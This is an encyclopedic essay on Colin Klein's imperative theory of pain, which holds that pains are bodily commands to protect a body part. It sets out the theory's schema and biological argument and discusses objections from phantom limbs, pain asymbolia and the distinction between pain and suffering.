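# Colin Klein's Imperative Theory of Pain

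## The theory: pain as a command to protect the body

The imperative theory of pain, a position in the philosophy of mind, holds that a pain is a command from the body to the person who feels it to protect some part of that body. Its fullest defence is Colin Klein's *What the Body Commands* (2015). On Klein's view, the pain of a sprained ankle is a command to keep weight off the ankle. The person can obey or disobey this command, but it cannot be accurate or inaccurate, because it does not describe anything. Many philosophers instead treat the pain as a kind of perception that represents damage in the ankle, correctly or incorrectly, much as sight represents a red apple on the table.

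Both sides agree that a pain has *intentional content*, which means that it is about something beyond itself, as a belief that it is raining is about the weather. They also agree that this content fixes what the pain feels like, a doctrine called intentionalism. Pain was long an awkward case for intentionalists, since an ache is not obviously about anything. They usually answered that pain has *indicative content*, which describes how things are and can be true or false. The philosopher Michael Tye, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that a throbbing pain represents a rapidly pulsing disorder and a pricking pain represents sudden damage to a tiny area at or just below the surface. Describing damage leaves out pain's unpleasantness, so Tye and David Bain (also one of Klein's critics) defend *evaluativism*, the view that a pain is unpleasant because it also represents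 the bodily disturbance as bad for the person who has it.

Klein accepts intentionalism but rejects the assumption that all content is descriptive. Unlike the statement "The door is shut," the command "Shut the door!" is neither true nor false, but someone can carry it out or fail to. In *Imperativism: The Big Picture* (2015), a post introducing his book, Klein therefore gives commands satisfaction conditions instead of truth conditions. Content of this kind is called *imperative content*. On Klein's view, a command still presupposes facts, such as that there is a door, without stating them.

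### From a ban on movement to a command to protect

Three philosophers reached the idea independently at about the same time. Klein published *An imperative theory of pain* in 2007, followed by Richard Hall's 2008 paper, which began from itches, and Manolo Martínez's 2011 paper on the painfulness of pain. Bain, a critic of the theory, was the first to call it "imperativism", as Martínez notes in *Pain as Reasons*.

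Defenders of the theory disagreed about what the command was. Martínez's version, in *A Summary of the Imperative Content Strategy*, runs roughly "Don't have that bodily disturbance!" Klein and Hall held that pains forbid movement, and Bain (2011), in *The Imperative View of Pain*, found an immediate problem with their wording, "stop doing what you're doing". An ankle can keep aching unchanged after a person sits down, or start aching while she is sitting, and it is unclear what she is supposed to stop. Klein sometimes phrased the command as a standing ban ("don't put weight on it"), which covers the resting ankle but not pain in organs that nobody moves at will. Maura Tumulty raised kidney stones as an objection to his view, and Bain asked whether labour pains really command a mother to avoid contractions.

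By 2015 Klein had replaced the ban on action with a command to protect a part of the body. This change helps the theory account for pain in parts that a person cannot move, because she can still protect them.

The 2015 theory is also *pure* imperativism, meaning that a pain has only imperative content. Hall's theory and Martínez's 2011 theory instead combine a command with a description of the body's condition. Bain (2017), in *Review of Klein, Colin. What the Body Commands*, adds that only Klein holds that unpleasant pains move people to act by being pains, and not just by being unpleasant. On Klein's view, even a mild pain that doesn't bother a person can make her shift her posture, and unpleasantness needs a separate account. Klein admits that it is hard to persuade people of the pure version. In the introductory post, he grants that a mixed theory has more explanatory resources and fits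 better with pain science, which tends to divide pain into sensory and affective parts. He defends the pure version partly because simple theories often turn out to have unexpected resources, but mainly because he came to think it was true.

### The schema

Every pain, on the 2015 account, has a content of one form:

*Keep B from E (with priority P)!*

B is a body part, E is a type of action, and P is a ranking. For the sprain, B is the ankle and E is bearing weight. For a burned arm, B is a patch of skin and E is contact. For legs that ache after a run, B is the legs and E is further exertion. The theory has to explain how pains differ using only these three variables.

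B determines where a pain is felt. A pain feels as if it is in the ankle because the command concerns the ankle. E determines the pain's quality. Klein's example, which Kononova (2025) quotes from the book in *The Intentional Content of Homeostatic Drives*, is a hand on a stove. The sharp pain at the moment of contact is a command to pull the hand away as fast as possible. The dull ache while the burn heals is a command to treat the same patch gingerly. The two pains feel different, though they concern the same body part, because they command different actions.

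P, the term for intensity, is the hardest to explain. Intentionalists want content alone to fix how pains feel, and Brian Cutter and Tye objected that it can't if a bad pain is just a mild one shouted. In *Imperativism and Pain Intensity*, Klein and Martínez reply that intensity can be part of a command's content. They model that content as the set of possible worlds in which the command is satisfied, but they add a ranking of those worlds. For example, "Raise money for Oxfam!" may mean that any sum will do, or that the more money comes in the better. The same worlds satisfy both commands, but only the second ranks some of them above others. On this account, a more intense pain in the foot makes its owner give up more of her other activities to look after the foot.

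Klein and Martínez also separate intensity from urgency. An aching toe becomes less urgent when a bear appears, though the ache itself may not have changed. P also doesn't have to match any quantity in the body. A painkiller, for example, weakens a pain without healing the injury. Klein expects this kind of mismatch, which perceptual theorists have to explain away.

### The argument from biological function

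Klein's positive argument for the imperative theory starts from how poorly pain tracks injury. If pain's job were to measure damage, it would be badly designed. According to Bain's review, pain often comes before damage, outlasts it, or occurs without any, and serious damage can occur long before pain or with no pain at all. A hand hurts as it nears a fire, while the skin is still whole. A sprain aches for weeks. People with grave wounds sometimes feel nothing until they have reached safety, which makes sense if pain's job is to keep a person still and the emergency requires her to move.

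Pain is nevertheless worth having. People with congenital insensitivity to pain do not live long; the Stanford Encyclopedia cites clinical literature on them going back to 1955. According to Bain, Klein attributes their early deaths to the combined effect of small, repeated injuries and strains that never heal, rather than to the unnoticed burns and wounds one might expect. A person who cannot feel a strained joint goes on loading it. Klein's argument relies heavily on this explanation, but the early deaths alone do not establish their cause. If acute injuries turned out to cause most of them, pain would look at least as much like an alarm as like a way of enforcing recovery.

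If Klein is right about the cause, the role of pain is to make people behave in ways that let the body recover. Klein groups pain with hunger, thirst, itch, breathlessness and the need to urinate as *homeostatic sensations*, which move a creature to act so as to keep some bodily quantity within acceptable limits. They are more flexible than reflexes, since a hungry and thirsty animal that sees a lion by the berries can drink at the river first. But they are less flexible than ordinary desires, because the animal can choose when and how to eat, but the demand for food persists whatever else it wants. They are also uninformative. For example, people can't discover by introspection that the feeling of suffocation comes from a build-up of carbon dioxide rather than a lack of oxygen, which Klein was astonished to learn.

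The last step goes from pain's role to its content. If two people are carrying a sofa and one is about to injure a finger, "Drop your end!" is more useful than a description of the danger. Klein thinks the same holds wherever a state has many possible causes and one fitting response. His example is a lifter whose lower back starts to hurt in the middle of a set of deadlifts. The lifter can't tell whether he has injured himself, is about to, or is just tired, but he knows he should stop. That command is easy to state, whereas a report would have to name something these causes have in common, and "disturbance" is about the best anyone has managed. Klein and Martínez have developed the idea in a formal model of signalling. People can still learn something about their bodies from pain, as Kononova explains on Klein's behalf with an analogy. Someone who hears "open the window" can work out that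 the window is shut, though the speaker's purpose was to get it opened.

This last step is the weakest. Bain pointed out in 2011 that an experience might inform a person about *behaviour*. It might represent that injury will follow unless she takes her weight off the ankle, much as a gap can look jumpable. Such a content would also link many causes to one response but, unlike a command, it would be true or false. So the unity of the response does not by itself show that pain is a command. Klein also needs the premise that people are free to ignore information, however relevant, but not a command from an authority they accept. That premise depends on his account of the body's authority. When a reader of the introductory post asked what rules govern the assignment of contents to experiences, Klein offered no rule. He replied that one looks at the function of the state and the ways it breaks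 down, and tries to tell a coherent story overall. The hard cases matter so much because that story could fail to explain them.

Grouping pain with hunger and thirst also raises a smaller problem. Bain asks why nobody feels hunger in the mouth if a sensation's location comes from the body part that its command concerns. Kononova reports Klein's answer that hunger and thirst have no location, and that people confuse them with the cramps and dry mouths that accompany them. She thinks this is too hasty, and cites an experiment in which cotton-wool rolls in the mouth made people drink more and for longer. But she also cites a finding that rats drank after a drug dehydrated them without reducing their saliva. This second result favors Klein, since it suggests that thirst can lead to drinking without a dry mouth.

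### Phantom limbs and headaches

Phantom limb pain has long been a problem for perceptual theories. The pain seems mistaken, as a hallucination is, yet nobody wants to deny that the patient is really in pain. Klein can respect both intuitions, because a command can mislead without being false. "Close the door!" misleads in a room without doors because it presupposes a door. A pain in a missing hand misleads in the same way, by presupposing a hand.

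Tumulty objects that a pain in a missing hand orders its owner to protect the hand, which she cannot do, so it is unclear what sort of content the pain has. In *Imperativism: But what about…?* (2015), a later post on the book, Klein answers that it is an intelligible command that is impossible to satisfy. People who receive impossible orders feel moved to try anyway, sometimes even knowing that the orders are impossible; friends who served in the army told him that this is one of the nastier features of boot camp. His answer works only if commands are not really statements about what one ought to do. If "ought" implies "can", then "you ought to protect your hand" makes no sense when said to someone without one, whereas imperatives carry no such condition. This seems right, and a constant demand that nobody can meet is also a fair description of what makes some chronic pain so wearing.

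Headaches, menstrual cramps and the pain of cancer are harder for the theory to explain, though Klein ranks them as the least serious objection. Protecting the part does no good and may make matters worse. In the same post, Klein answers that a headache is still a command to protect the head, and that obeying it doesn't help because the pain system has misfired. Descartes already accepted in the sixth *Meditation* that even the best pain system a body could have would sometimes do this. In the book, Klein suggests that a brief shortage of blood may be a useful trigger for pain in muscles that are working hard, and that development may have spread the same receptors to the head, where they are less useful.

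*Pain Experiences and Their Link to Action* (Coninx 2020) gives the most careful reply to this, and much of it draws on Klein's own premises. Phantom pains are rare enough to count as misfires, but headaches and gut pains are too common for that. Klein himself rejects the option of treating them as false alarms from an overcautious system, because pain seizes attention and interrupts whatever else the creature is doing. More damagingly, Coninx argues that these pains often do help, through behaviour that the schema leaves out. People with bowel cramps curl up, knead the abdomen or warm it, and the cramps ease while the gut muscle goes on working. An infant's screams bring a parent. Migraine sends people to lie still, away from light and noise, while cluster headaches make them restless. If function fixes content, as Klein says, the command in a cramp ought to be something like "warm your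 belly".

Klein could accept commands of that sort, but he would then lose the tidy link between E and quality, because a cramping pain in the thigh and one in the gut would command quite different things. Or he could say that the old protection command misfired and that the results later acquired a use through evolution. Coninx finds this speculative, and partly at odds with evidence that the muscles of the inner organs evolved separately from those of the limbs. She calls the difficulty the *unification problem*: no single type of protective command covers all pains. The problem also arises in simple cases. Bain had asked why the pain of a knock on the shin should command a person to pull the leg back and not also to rub it, yelp and grimace, which people do just as promptly.

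Klein's reply still has some force, because "Protect your head" is a content of sorts and gives all pains something in common. But since protecting the head turns out to be irrelevant, the argument meant to establish that content no longer supports it.

### Showers, stings and spiders

When pain makes someone leap out of a scalding shower, Bain doubts that the leap is aimed at recuperation; it looks like defence. The schema still fits the case well enough (keep the skin from contact with the water), so the objection applies to the biological account. Klein's list of pains includes the pain of a hand nearing a fire, and his paper with Martínez gives pain the broader job of keeping bodies "intact and well-functioning". That formulation is surely better. It makes convalescence only part of what pain is for, so the theory can rely less on the contested explanation of why people without pain die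 young.

Bain's other doubt is about how specific the commands are. Sharp and dull pains are easy to tell apart by what they command, but burning and stinging pains are not. Touching a hot stove and touching nettles both produce a command to pull the hand away quickly, yet the two pains feel very different. Klein could distinguish them with more specific commands, but a command that specifies the exact movement leaves the person no choice about how to obey. That choice was supposed to distinguish homeostatic sensations from reflexes, so pain would become close to a reflex. An intermediate level of detail may avoid both problems, though the stove example doesn't show what it would be.

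The remaining objection is that states other than pain may have the same kind of content. Bain's early example was the urge not to step forward at a cliff edge, which would have counted as a pain under the earlier version of the theory, in which pains were bans on movement. The 2015 schema avoids this problem because it specifies a body part to protect. Coninx therefore compares pains with emotions that also protect a specific body part. A person who touches nettles feels a stinging pain and pulls her hand away, which spares her further stings. A person who sees a spider on her hand, in a country with dangerous spiders, feels panic and pulls her hand away, which spares her a bite. Someone with sunburned arms keeps them from touching anything because of the pain, and someone with bare arms in a filthy station toilet does the same out of disgust. In each pair, the action is the same, happens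 without deliberation, and protects the same part of the body. Klein accepts that some emotions are commands, and by his own method the panic and disgust should have the same content as the pains, even though they are not pains.

One could answer that fear commands its owner to get away from the *spider*, whereas pain commands her to do something with her *hand*. Experience supports this answer, since nobody feels fear of a spider as located in the hand. But Coninx replies that one could equally describe the nettle sting as a command to get away from the nettle, and that nothing in the biology favours one description over the other. She has a point, because the two states are told apart by how they feel, and the theory was supposed to explain how they feel by what they command. She limits her conclusion to arguments from biological function, so it doesn't count against those that start from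 the felt push of pain or from the brain.

She argues that giving up purity doesn't solve the problem either. Adding a description of bodily damage to the command would help distinguish pain from fear, but the command would still have to fit both the migraine and the sunburn. In Martínez's later version, the command is to see to it that the bodily disturbance does not exist, which covers cooling cream, painkillers and a visit to the doctor. This is so broad that the sufferer can no longer tell what to do without further thought, and a person who snatches her hand away from a spider is also obeying it.

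## Why pain motivates, and the patients it does not move

Being told to do something doesn't by itself make anyone want to do it. In Bain's 2011 example, a five-year-old retaliates against a parent by ordering the parent to bed without dinner. The parent understands the order but feels no urge to obey it. If a pain in the ankle is an order to keep weight off the ankle, Klein has to explain why it motivates the person who feels it when the child's order doesn't motivate the parent.

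Klein argues that pain motivates because people accept the body as a *practical authority*, a source whose commands they treat as reasons to act without deliberating each time. He adapts the idea, which goes back to Hobbes, from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz. According to Bain's review, he compares a person's relation to her body with a citizen's relation to the state. A driver who accepts the state's authority stops at a red light on an empty road because the light is red. In Klein's simplified version, such a command gives its recipient a first-order reason to obey it and a second-order reason to keep taking that first reason into account. This acceptance stays in the background, and Klein adds that people never decided to give it; they accept the body's authority because they care about their bodies before they reflect on anything.

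Treating pain as a command from an authority the person accepts helps to explain why pain, like hunger, leaves her more choice than a reflex does but less than a desire does. She can decide how to carry out the command, but it remains binding even while she disobeys it. Someone who runs for a bus on a sprained ankle still feels the demand to stop.

### The soldier and the limp

Assaf, a reader commenting on *Imperativism*, the later of Klein's two posts about the book, doubted that authority works like this. A soldier who concludes that an order is illegal, or that her commander isn't thinking clearly, is no longer moved by the order. But someone running from a wolf may be completely sure that her ankle doesn't matter just now, and she will limp anyway. Assaf thought pain looked more like an officer pushing a parachutist out of a plane than ordering her to jump.

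Klein replied that some meditators and people with long-term pain may really talk themselves out of the body's authority, though he wasn't sure what to make of such reports. Once the soldier starts weighing up a particular order, she has already stopped treating it as authoritative, even if she complies out of prudence. She can deliberate about the order's source, considering whether to accept this officer and whether the officer's authority extends to this case. That kind of deliberation doesn't work with the body, because acceptance rests on care, and for good biological reasons people can't easily think themselves out of caring.

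The comparison with a push seems wrong. A parachutist who has been pushed falls whatever she decides, whereas people do sometimes run on bad ankles. Reasoning can't stop the pain from motivating them to stay off the ankle, but Klein should expect that for as long as they accept the body's authority. Assaf's stronger point is that ordinary acceptance responds to argument and this kind hardly does. Klein explains the difference by saying that this acceptance rests on care, which is believable, since care in general is hard to change by argument. But the explanation now depends on care, and the comparison with officers becomes less informative as the body's authority looks less like theirs.

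Bain had raised a similar doubt in 2011, before Klein's book introduced authority. He argued that a command can cause an urge but can't be one. Insisting that pain-commands are special in this respect, he said, is like explaining the jiggling of particles in a fluid by picturing a balloon punched by abstract objects, and then adding that abstract objects can punch at the molecular level. He also considered the suggestion that people obey the pain system because it knows best. Suppose a woman knows that her pain system is faulty, and that a light caress causing agony in her hand carries no risk of injury. A system she knows to be faulty no longer has authority over her, yet she still has an excellent reason to pull her hand away.

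The 2015 theory can answer part of this objection. The urge now comes from a command together with its acceptance, so the command doesn't have to be an urge by itself. Klein also treats unpleasantness as a separate state, which can give a person another reason to escape the caress. And because acceptance rests on care rather than on the body's track record, he can say that people obey the body even when they know its commands are silly. But the caress is still awkward for him, because caring about a hand gives its owner a reason to protect it from harm, and she knows that no harm is coming. Either her care moves her without giving her a good reason, which brings back Assaf's push, or her only good reason is the unpleasantness. Klein probably has to accept that each is partly true.

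### Patients who feel pain and do nothing about it

Klein thinks the most serious objection to his theory comes from pains that don't motivate at all, and the clearest case is *pain asymbolia*, a rare result of brain damage. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel named the condition in 1928. When they pricked or pinched their first patient, or struck her with hard objects, she never pulled her arm back forcefully or tried to avoid the investigator. The German-language article *Pain asymbolia* describes another of Schilder's patients, a 44-year-old woman who developed the condition after surgeons removed a tumour from her left parietal lobe. When someone stuck a needle into her finger, she complained of pain, smiled, and offered her other fingers.

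Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda (1988), in *Asymbolia for pain*, described six more patients, all with damage to one side of the brain. Blocked blood flow had caused the damage in five, and bleeding after an injury in the sixth. None withdrew from painful stimuli anywhere on the body. Bain (2014), in *Pains that Don't Hurt*, collects the clinical details from these and older reports. The investigators used pinches, pinpricks, electric shocks, and hot and cold water. Berthier's patients didn't wince, and some of them laughed. But they said they felt pain, and their heart rate and sweating increased much as anyone's would. They had also felt pain normally for years before the damage.

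They were also indifferent to threats that caused no pain. Investigators threatened patients with hammers, knives and needles and got no reaction. Five of Berthier's six patients did not react to verbal threats. Some of Stengel's patients put their fingers into flames, and one jammed objects into her eyelids. Carrothers (2023), in *Is Pain Necessarily Unpleasant*, quotes a 1940 report by Hemphill and Stengel on a man who made no effort to avoid a lorry sounding its horn behind him. When he learned that he could no longer walk alone on the main road, he admitted "with considerable heat" that he had heard the horn and known what it was.

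Nikola Grahek, whose book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* made asymbolia famous among philosophers, held that pain has a sensory part and an emotional part, and that patients with asymbolia keep only the sensory part because brain damage has disconnected the two. If he is right, some pains have no motivating force, which is a problem for pure imperativism. Klein replies in *What pain asymbolia really shows* that Grahek has mischaracterised the condition. Losing the emotional part of pain would explain why a patient ignores a pin, but not why he ignores a horn. People born unable to feel pain also lack its emotional part, yet they still try to avoid injuries they can see coming.

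Klein infers that people with pain asymbolia have lost the capacity to care about the integrity of their bodies. On his account, their pains are still commands, but they no longer accept the body's authority to issue them. He therefore predicts that pain will fail to motivate only when the body's authority has broken down generally, and he thinks patients experience this breakdown as a kind of dissociation.

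Klein extends the account to morphine, partly from experience. At 13 he badly fractured an ankle, and after a shot of morphine in the emergency room he still felt the pain but couldn't see what it had to do with him. He didn't much care about the upcoming surgery or the long rehabilitation either. Klein's account predicts this broad indifference, but it may be too broad to support the account. If a drug makes a boy indifferent to nearly everything, his indifference to his ankle doesn't show that pain depends on care for the *body* in particular. Bain also pointed out in 2011 that people who take morphine for chronic pain still flinch at a pinprick. He suggested that the drug removes the anxiety and depression around the pain but leaves the pain's motivating force intact. If so, these patients haven't rejected the body's authority. Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still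 Pain*, grant that morphine makes a poor test case, since its effect is brief and the people describing it are "very, very high".

### What the damage takes away

Bain agrees that asymbolics have lost care for their bodies, but he asks why that should make any difference to pain. If pain moves people by commanding them, a person who doesn't care about her body still receives the command. Bain's own answer is evaluativist: an unpleasant pain represents damage as bad, and damage strikes a person as bad, in the relevant sense, only if she cares about the thing damaged. Similarly, only someone who cares about a vase feels afraid when a rock is falling towards it. On this view, the asymbolic's pain itself has changed, because it no longer represents damage as bad and so is no longer unpleasant or motivating.

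Bain was criticising Klein's 2007 theory and an unpublished paper of Klein's. Klein's book answers Bain's question by saying that care matters because it sustains the body's authority. Klein therefore explains asymbolics' indifference by a loss of care that removes this authority, while Bain explains it by the loss of care alone. Both accounts have trouble with the fact that asymbolics still drink when they are thirsty. Bain suggests that they no longer care whether their bodies are damaged but still care whether their bodies' needs are met. Klein has more to explain, because he treats thirst as another command from the same body, and if the body has lost its authority, thirst should stop motivating too. Klein does say only that asymbolics have lost care "in whatever way is relevant to pain", and authority can be limited in scope. But he needs some independent reason for drawing the limit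 between pain and thirst.

Bain's review raises another difficulty. According to Klein's book, a pain's felt location depends partly on where it directs the person's care. People without that care should therefore have pains with no clear location, and Bain says there is no evidence of this. There may be a little evidence in a passage that Duval and Klein reproduce from Schilder and Stengel, who pricked their first patient's left hand. She answered that it did hurt, that she didn't know what it was, and that perhaps it was her heart, and she clutched her chest. But her answer is weak evidence, because her brain damage also affected her language.

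Philip Gerrans develops Klein's comparison with *depersonalisation*, a condition in which people feel detached from their own experiences. One depersonalised patient said that pain in their own body felt like somebody else's. In *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* (2020), Gerrans traces asymbolia to low activity in the anterior insula, a region of cortex that he thinks turns bodily signals into felt emotion. On this account, the brain predicts distress, none arrives, and the patient reports that the pain doesn't seem to be hers. But the damage in asymbolia is usually further back, so in *Pain suffering and the self* (2024) he places the fault in the posterior insula, which integrates basic signals from the body. There the brain fails to attribute the damage signal to the self, so the later stages that produce distress never start. Klein holds that the agent has changed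 and the sensation hasn't, whereas Gerrans thinks that a changed sense of self alters the experience as well. His account fits indifference to pinpricks better than indifference to a lorry's horn, because the horn is not a signal of bodily damage that the patient could disown.

Martínez (2023), in *Grahek-Style Imperativism*, thinks Klein overlooks how disruptive a signal can be to someone who doesn't care what it is about. A flood of text messages about a stranger's stolen bicycle is hard to ignore, and a song stuck in one's head interferes with other tasks whatever its words mean. So pain should at least distract asymbolics, but they seem to ignore it without effort. Martínez proposes that the brain first registers possible damage to the body, then combines this with information about the person's goals and circumstances to produce a command. In asymbolia, brain damage blocks the second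 step, leaving a description of the body without a command. This explains why asymbolics aren't distracted, but Klein can't adopt it, because on pure imperativism a state without a command isn't a pain. The proposal also has to be extended to cover spoken warnings, and Martínez allows that a loss of care may be part of the explanation.

The evidence for all of them is thin. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases. According to *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, Berthier's team tested its patients soon after their strokes, the damage often spread beyond the insula, and no later study had replicated the finding. Trevor Griffith and Adrian Kind argued in 2024 that what asymbolics feel isn't pain, partly because some patients said that the pinprick didn't hurt. Duval and Klein reply that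 people with an unprecedented experience will naturally describe it inconsistently, and that doctors may have misdiagnosed those who never called anything painful. That reply is reasonable, but excluding the misdiagnosed patients shrinks an already tiny sample. If Griffith and Kind are right, asymbolics are no counterexample to Klein's theory, because they aren't in pain.

The most useful new patient would be someone who ignores pinpricks but jumps out of the way of lorries. Such a patient would refute Klein's prediction and count against Bain's explanation, but Grahek and Martínez could easily accommodate the case. Klein and Duval explain in *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?* (2023) that neuropsychologists traditionally give more weight to cases where one ability is lost and another spared than to deficits that occur together, since a single lesion can hit neighbouring regions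 with unrelated functions. One clear case of this kind would therefore be stronger evidence than another dozen patients indifferent to both pins and hammers. Berthier's sixth patient, who did react to verbal threats, is a step towards such a case, and Carrothers argues that not all the reported asymbolics lacked bodily care. Frédérique de Vignemont has offered other counterexamples to the link between pain and care, but in *Pain, care, and the body* (2017), Klein considers them weak.

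Two further tests would help. If Klein is right, depersonalised people with no brain damage should also be less moved by pain, and less protective of their bodies generally. Duval and Klein cite an estimate that as many as 70% of people have at least one episode of depersonalisation, so there are plenty of people to study. Researchers could also pinch an asymbolic patient while she is doing a demanding task. If she doesn't withdraw but her performance drops, the pain is still affecting her in some way, as Klein would expect. If her performance doesn't drop either, Martínez's account looks better. Neither test would do much to decide between Klein and Bain, because they expect nearly the same behaviour and disagree about whether the pain itself has changed.

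### What accepting the body's authority amounts to

In his review, Bain presents Klein with a dilemma. Accepting the body's authority might just mean being disposed to obey its commands. In that case, saying that asymbolics have stopped accepting it adds little to saying that pain no longer moves them. Or acceptance might require more, such as taking the body's commands to be reasons. But infants and animals may not be capable of that, and pain obviously moves them.

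Klein's appeal to care is the natural solution. Care that comes before reflection doesn't require a grasp of reasons, so a baby could have it. It is also more than a disposition to obey pain, because a man who had lost only that disposition would still have got out of the lorry's way. Bain can hardly object to the notion, since he relies on it in his 2014 paper. He describes bodily care there as a standing attitude that requires no concepts, and he denies that it is too demanding for animals.

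Appealing to care gives authority a smaller role in explaining why pain motivates. If care is enough to make a baby favour a sore leg, nothing in the baby corresponds to Hart and Raz's citizen, who recognises a command and treats it as settling what to do. Klein could keep the full account of authority for adults and explain the other cases by care alone. But adults limp for much the same reasons as babies and dogs do, so it would be odd if authority were needed to explain the limp only in adults.

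## Pain and suffering as two different states

A command isn't unpleasant in itself, so if an ankle pain is only a command to protect the ankle, something else has to explain why it feels bad. Klein accepts this and denies that pains necessarily hurt. In The Brains Blog's *Pain vs Suffering*, he distinguishes pain from suffering, a feeling he also calls "hurt" or "painfulness". Suffering can attach to many mental states besides pain, so people can be painfully hungry, tired or lonely. For convenience he treats suffering and feeling bad as the same thing, though he notes that suffering is only one way of feeling bad. Sticking a foot in a bucket of worms, for example, feels bad but doesn't hurt. The English word "pain" blurs the distinction between pain and suffering. As the moral philosopher R. M. Hare noted, it can mean the sensation, the sensation together with its hurting, the cause of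 the sensation or, more rarely, the hurting alone.

Part of Klein's argument for the distinction is that pain and suffering motivate different actions. A pain in the ankle moves a person to protect the ankle, whereas suffering moves her to get rid of the pain. She might take morphine so that she can keep exercising, which would end the pain but make the injury worse. Heartbreak should move a person to go out and make friends, but if it is painful, it may instead move him to drink gin in a dark room or join the French Foreign Legion.

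The morphine example shows that someone in pain can have two conflicting aims, but not that two separate feelings produce them. A single unpleasant feeling might make the person want to protect the injured ankle, while an ordinary desire not to feel bad makes them want a painkiller. Seamus Barker, a reader commenting on the post, also doubted that evolution would produce an urge to end suffering that was unrelated to maintaining the body. He thought suffering was simply an imperfect mechanism for getting people to protect their bodies.

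Klein's other argument is that pain and suffering can each occur without the other. Everyone in this debate agrees that hunger, grief and loneliness can hurt without being pains. The dispute is over whether there are pains that don't hurt. Hare thought most people could feel the point of a needle drawn gently across the skin as a pain without disliking it. Barker replied that such a sensation is too weak to command anything, and that pain moves people only once it becomes suffering. Klein answered with a more ordinary case, in which he feels a slight pain in his buttock while sitting in a chair, shifts because of it, and thinks no more about it.

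Bain replies that mild pains are unpleasant, just mildly so. He also rejects Klein's appeal to lobotomy patients who say their chronic pain no longer bothers them. He explains these cases much as he explained morphine's effect, arguing that only the emotions around the pain have gone. In *Why Take Painkillers?*, Bain (2017) cites a report that such patients still complain loudly about pinpricks and mild burns.

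Introspection probably can't settle the chair case, because the slight pain ends as soon as the person moves, and she has very little chance to tell faint unpleasantness from none. Klein's best support is the comparison with hunger, since mild hunger seems to make people eat without feeling bad. But an opponent can treat hunger and thirst the same way as pain. Antti Kauppinen (2020), in *Relational Imperativism About Affective Valence*, accepts that mild thirst is mildly unpleasant. Pain asymbolia would be a much clearer case of pain without suffering, if what those patients feel is pain.

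### Suffering as a command about pain

Klein says he has no full theory of suffering. In the final chapter of his book, he tentatively suggests that suffering is also a command, with roughly the content *Don't have M!*, where M is another of the person's mental states. This makes it a *second-order* command, because it concerns a mental state rather than the body. According to Bain, the two commands would come from different sources. The body would command the person to protect her ankle, for example, and she would command herself not to have the pain. Klein adds that the proposal's plausibility depends on how evaluative feeling bad is, since a second-order command is no more evaluative than a first-order one.

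Klein thinks pleasantness has the same structure as suffering, in that it too is a feeling directed at another mental state. In *The Penumbral Theory of Masochistic Pleasure* (2014), he uses this structure to explain how something can be painful and pleasant at once. In some apparent cases, people are only putting up with pain for the sake of something else, but a child wiggling a loose tooth keeps going back to the pain itself. Klein thinks such pains are pleasant because they are close to the limit of what the person can bear, which is also why Sichuan food can be a pleasure in a way that merely spicy food is not. Being near the limit may please people because it is new, because they are exercising self-control, or because they trust the person keeping them there.

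On this account, the child pressing on a tooth has a pain, the pain hurts, and the hurting is pleasant. A parent at a graduation may feel the reverse, a pleasure that hurts because she knows it will fade when her son moves away. Klein argues that these two experiences are distinguishable, which they wouldn't be if pleasantness and painfulness both attached directly to the same underlying state. If we add the book's proposal about commands, the child's pleasure would be a command to have more of a command to have less pain. This is a fair description of someone who keeps pressing on a tooth and backing off, even though it sounds absurd.

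Klein also suggests that pain usually hurts because it pulls people's attention away from whatever else they are doing. He adds that pain can threaten a person's identity as an agent, drawing on work on torture by Elaine Scarry and David Sussman. Bain objects that if being driven by an urge were enough to cause suffering, all felt urges should be unpleasant. But the urge to stop running at the edge of a cliff seems neutral, and some urges are pleasurable.

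In his paper on painkillers, Bain also argues that intrusion can't be what makes pain bad. He imagines Stan, a contented old man walking barefoot along a beach at sunset, a few minutes before a painless death that he expects and doesn't mind. In one version, Stan steps on a sharp stone, feels a brief, intense pain and misses the moment when the sun goes down. In the other, a rustle in the bushes distracts him just as much and he misses the same moment. The version with the stone seems slightly worse for him, though the pain was no more intrusive than the rustle. Klein can accept this if he holds only that intrusion helps to *cause* suffering. But Bain complains that Klein's book doesn't distinguish between what suffering is, what causes it and what is bad about it.

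A gap in Klein's causal account also makes asymbolia harder to explain. If asymbolic patients' pains don't hurt, his proposal implies that the patients have stopped commanding themselves to be rid of those pains, and Bain asks why. Klein seems tempted to answer that a person has no reason to want a pain gone once it no longer drives her to act. But he also attributes this second-order command to natural selection and to pain's association with negative emotions, and Bain sees no reason why the patients' brain damage should have removed those causes too.

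### Which of the two states feels bad?

In *More of me! Less of me!*, Barlassina and Hayward (2019) agree with Klein that unpleasantness is a command about one's own mental states. They think he was wrong to treat the command and its target as separate states, because he then has to say which of them feels bad. In their example, George has his hand under scalding water. On Klein's proposal, George has a pain and a command not to have that pain.

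If the command is what feels bad, then the pain itself is neutral, and the unpleasant state is a command to get rid of something neutral. Barlassina and Hayward find this absurd, because people want to be rid of whatever feels bad. This might not trouble Klein, since he holds that suffering is directed at the pain, and ending the pain would normally end the command too.

But a thought experiment in Bain's paper makes this reply less convincing. He aimed it at philosophers who explain unpleasantness as a desire not to be in pain, but it works equally well against explaining it as a command. Someone in agony cries that she wants the pain to stop. If a doctor gives her morphine that leaves the pain but removes all its unpleasantness, she has what she asked for. If the doctor instead replaces the pain with an equally unpleasant itch, she will complain that he misunderstood her. This seems right,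 and it suggests that she wanted to be rid of the unpleasantness rather than the pain itself.

Another possibility is that the pain itself feels bad because the command is directed at it. The command then has the right target. But by the same reasoning, a command to have more of an experience should make that experience pleasant, and Barlassina and Hayward argue that it often doesn't. A smoker can have an urge to feel smoke hitting the back of her throat while she is feeling it, and the sensation may still be neutral or even unpleasant.

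Klein can answer this example because he counts the urge to smoke as a homeostatic sensation like hunger, which would make it a command to smoke and not a command to have a feeling in the throat. Barlassina and Hayward have a better example in their celibate ascetic, who wants his sexual arousal to end although it remains thoroughly pleasant. They use him against desire theories, but they think an urge not to have an experience can also leave it pleasant. Klein would need a theory of which commands about experiences make them feel good or bad, and he doesn't have one.

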